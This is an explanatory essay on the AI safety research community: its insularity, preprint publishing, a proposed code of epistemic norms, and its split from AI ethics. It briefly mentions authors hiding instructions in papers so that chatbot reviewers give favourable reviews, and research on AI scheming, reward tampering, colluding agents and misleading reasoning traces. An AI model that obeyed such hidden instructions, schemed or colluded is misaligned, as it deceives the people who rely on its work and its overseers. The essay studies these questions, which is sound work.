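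The special issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they wanted peer review to be "supportive" and that contributors reviewed one another's papers. Reviewers elsewhere had objected to papers that discussed power or seemed negative about the computing community. Reviewers who share an author's outlook are a weaker check than strangers, which is also a common complaint about AI safety forums. But the editors' experience suggests that mainstream reviewers can be insular too.

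### What the community replied

The community has said little about the study. When someone posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the three comments addressed only the writing and formatting. Outside critics have used it more. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* cites it when describing a culture that "drives much of today's research" and policymaking, which is stronger than the study's own statement that the community's claims were gaining influence.

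In *aog's Shortform*, aog defends close-knit "scenes" against the general charge of insularity, arguing that people who share a framework can develop ideas that would seem strange to outsiders. The post describes several scenes with different aims. One, which includes MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI, wants to pause or stop AI development. Another, which includes Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, works on practical safety techniques for existing kinds of models.

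Opinion within the field is divided. MIRI's and ControlAI's leaders signed the statement against Anthropic, while METR has staff working inside the company. But people who disagree sharply about what to do can still share assumptions about which dangers matter most, so these divisions do not rule out the narrowness that Ahmed and colleagues described.

One reader who replied to Transformer agreed that the field was insular and thought this made it bad at talking to the public. The reader said researchers released technical papers in raw form, appealed to billions of future lives, and told few stories about particular people.

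### Publishing quickly, without reviewers

Researchers usually defend publishing outside journals by arguing that journals are too slow for AI. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel they have no time to spend writing.

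Formal peer review in machine learning is also in poor condition. Overworked reviewers have handed papers to ChatGPT. ICML, a major conference, condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a chatbot. University researchers post preprints too, and Adam Gleave of the safety non-profit FAR.AI said people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. AI safety's publishing habits are therefore less unusual than a comparison with biology or physics would suggest.

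Slow publication only partly explains why safety researchers outside universities avoid ordinary machine learning venues. In 2023 David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons they gave: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy to write them and nobody wanted to. The first two reasons do not depend on how quickly journals respond.

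Transformer reported criticisms of the growth of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the step-by-step computations inside a neural network. Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text, complained that newcomers ignored academic venues and so reinvented existing methods. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

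Critics compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language. They feared that worried researchers would read too much into a model's behaviour, as the earlier researchers had with apes. Most of the papers came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already believed that AGI might be close. The critics took scheming seriously and wanted better evidence. METR's Frontier Risk Report moved closer to what they wanted by favouring evidence from real incidents.

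The field's insularity also makes employers rely more on personal recommendations. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take on someone already known than to vet a stranger.

Companies can be worse publishers of research than non-profits that post their own work, because they may filter papers to protect their image. A former OpenAI researcher said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

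### A proposed code for safety research

In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code with eight principles in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. The principles include releasing data and code, reporting failures, matching claims to evidence, and having someone else try to break important results. Navaie argues that safety research needs stricter rules than ordinary AI research because it has to show that something will not happen. A model that behaves well in 99.9 percent of tests may be a success by ordinary standards, but a safety researcher needs to know about the failures in the other 0.1 percent.

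The code asks for more evidence as more depends on a claim.

| Type of claim | Minimum expected |
|---|---|
| Early idea | Label guesses as guesses, list uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| Finding meant to steer research | Plan the analysis in advance, report null results, provide materials for replication |
| Claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk | Independent replication or a hostile check, with a red-team report |
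| Claim used to justify releasing a model | All eight principles |

This is a sensible answer to fears of losing speed, since a forum post about a new idea would need little extra work. Authors could also share dangerous or commercially sensitive material only with vetted checkers, or delay its release. A committee would have to give its reasons, and its members would sign a public record of the decision.

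Navaie tested the need for the code on ten alignment papers, as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations in some substance and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Only one met the standard for transparency, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers is a very small sample. When a researcher finds no cases among n papers, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval that Navaie used (the Wilson interval) is:

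1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / (10 + 3.84) ≈ 27.8%

The true share of papers with an independent check could be as high as about 28 percent. If the full study covers 30 papers and again finds none with a check, this upper limit will fall to about 11 percent.

The measure probably also misses some checks, because other teams usually replicate a finding after its publication, too late for the original paper to cite them. Navaie coded all ten papers alone and had no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, where independent replication is also uncommon.

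A second exercise scored eight influential papers on each principle, from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met). Independent verification scored zero only for red-teaming papers. Papers on learning from human feedback averaged 0.75, and the single papers on interpretability and robustness each scored 1, for partial verification. These averages do not support Navaie's statement that independent verification scored near zero in every area. Full reporting and structured records of uncertainty scored zero in every area, so the case for those two principles is stronger.

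An organisation that adopted the code alone would work more slowly than its rivals, which is the proposal's greatest difficulty. Navaie suggests that conferences could make the rules a condition of acceptance, or that funders could set aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Coefficient Giving has awarded more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. If all of that had counted as safety research, roughly $10 million to $20 million would have gone to these attempts. Funding them is the easiest part of the plan to try, because a funder could start without any laboratory's agreement.

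### Is AI ethics a separate field?

Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. Many work on the same systems as AI safety researchers but publish elsewhere and have different funders. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the separation is a mistake. They define a project as part of AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on biased hiring software would therefore count as much as research on rogue agents.

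They expect many safety researchers to accept this definition if asked. But they distinguish the concept people believe they are using (the "manifest" concept) from the one people use to classify actual cases (the "operative" concept). In practice, safety researchers and organisations often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal, and tend to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems or as a branch of safety engineering.

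Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept it would be best to have. They argue that the boundary matters because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with and whom governments invite as experts. They prefer the broad definition for two reasons. First, it reveals connections between subjects that people now treat as separate. For example, interpretability might expose both deception by a model and discrimination that tests of its answers would miss. Second, it requires people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, whatever its label. They conclude that the two groups should work together much more closely and that both should take part in political discussions of AI safety.

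The argument is persuasive about who should be in those discussions, but less decisive about how funding should be spent. A funder could accept the broad definition and still spend everything on preventing extinction if it believed that would do the most good. The definition also depends on a project's aim, so two teams could run the same interpretability experiment for different reasons and only one would be doing safety research. And developers might find a broad label convenient, since they could present routine work on making chatbots polite as a contribution to safety.

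### What 3,550 papers have in common

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured how far apart the AI ethics and AI safety literatures are. They took 1,770 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they combined 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. They used software to compare the words in titles and abstracts. One of the two researchers then read each title and abstract and assigned up to three types of risk and ways of reducing it.

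| Mainly in ethics papers | In both | Mainly in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| No way to appeal an automated decision | Models that nobody can explain | Tampering with an agent's rewards |
| Software that manages workers | Unreliable benchmarks | AI that improves itself |
| Data collected without consent | Weak governance | Agents that collude |
| Unequal environmental harm | Malicious use | Written reasoning that misstates how a model reached its answer |

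Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety often approach the same subject differently. Ethics researchers want explanations that help people affected by a decision, while safety researchers want to understand and control the model. In work on governance, ethics researchers tend to focus on who is liable for harm, and safety researchers on how to keep a system reliable.

The wording of AI safety and AI ethics papers has grown more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the ethics average. The fields may be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Their collection method could also affect the result, because they left out blog posts, where safety researchers publish much of their newest work, and ethics papers from other journals and conferences. The study is good evidence that the subjects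 overlap, but weaker evidence of how much they overlap.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of handling the divide: attacking the other side, ignoring it, sharing a conference without really engaging, or working together on common problems while being open about disagreements. They favour the last, and shared benchmarks would be an obvious place to start.

Some experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought the AI safety and AI ethics communities had similar goals, and that the harder problem was finding collaborators in the other community. They liked the meetings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings the two together, but felt the meetings still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

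### Do the same funders and hubs narrow the questions?

Money and social ties plausibly shape the field's agenda. Researchers need salaries, and a few like-minded donors have supplied much of the money. Many researchers also live in Berkeley, San Francisco or London, where colleagues are often friends or partners. In a 2024 paper on mechanistic interpretability, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

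Most of the evidence is anecdotal. *The Seeker's Game*, a collection of sketches of effective altruists in Berkeley, draws on formal interviews with fewer than ten people and includes some stories chosen because they were surprising. Hendrycks may be right about why interpretability became popular, but runs an organisation with a competing agenda. Some evidence also suggests that the field is open to criticism. Under its old name, Coefficient Giving paid people to challenge its views, and it is now the main funder of Transformer, which published the criticism of the field's insularity.

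Better evidence would come from comparing what researchers study when their funding changes. The Future Fund's collapse offers a natural test. Suppose that 20 percent of its grantees' papers were about forecasting AI before the collapse and 8 percent two years later, while the share at similar groups with other funders fell from 18 to 15 percent. These figures are invented. The drop linked to losing the fund would be:

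(20 − 8) − (18 − 15) = 9 percentage points

A large difference would suggest that the fund had been sustaining work on the topic, but a small one would be harder to interpret because another funder with the same interests might have stepped in, as Open Philanthropy did with the prize contest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their labelled papers, so someone could add each paper's funders and check whether papers with the same funders tend to address the same risks.

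Funders' own records would be even more revealing. If rejected applicants later switched to a funder's preferred topics, the funder probably changed what they studied. If they found money elsewhere and continued their original work, the funder had less effect. Even a clear narrowing of research topics would not prove harm, since a young field may do well to concentrate on its most urgent problems. Critics would also need to show that the field had neglected a question that turned out to matter.

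Taking company money instead would bring its own pressures. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that technology firms already steer AI research towards their interests through their computing resources and their dominance of major conferences. The next wave of donations may come from people who made their money at those firms. Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* predicts an unprecedented amount of money from share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI and from OpenAI's new foundation. Hundreds of new donors could fund research on questions that the older foundations passed over, but many of them will have learned about AI risk while working at the same few companies.
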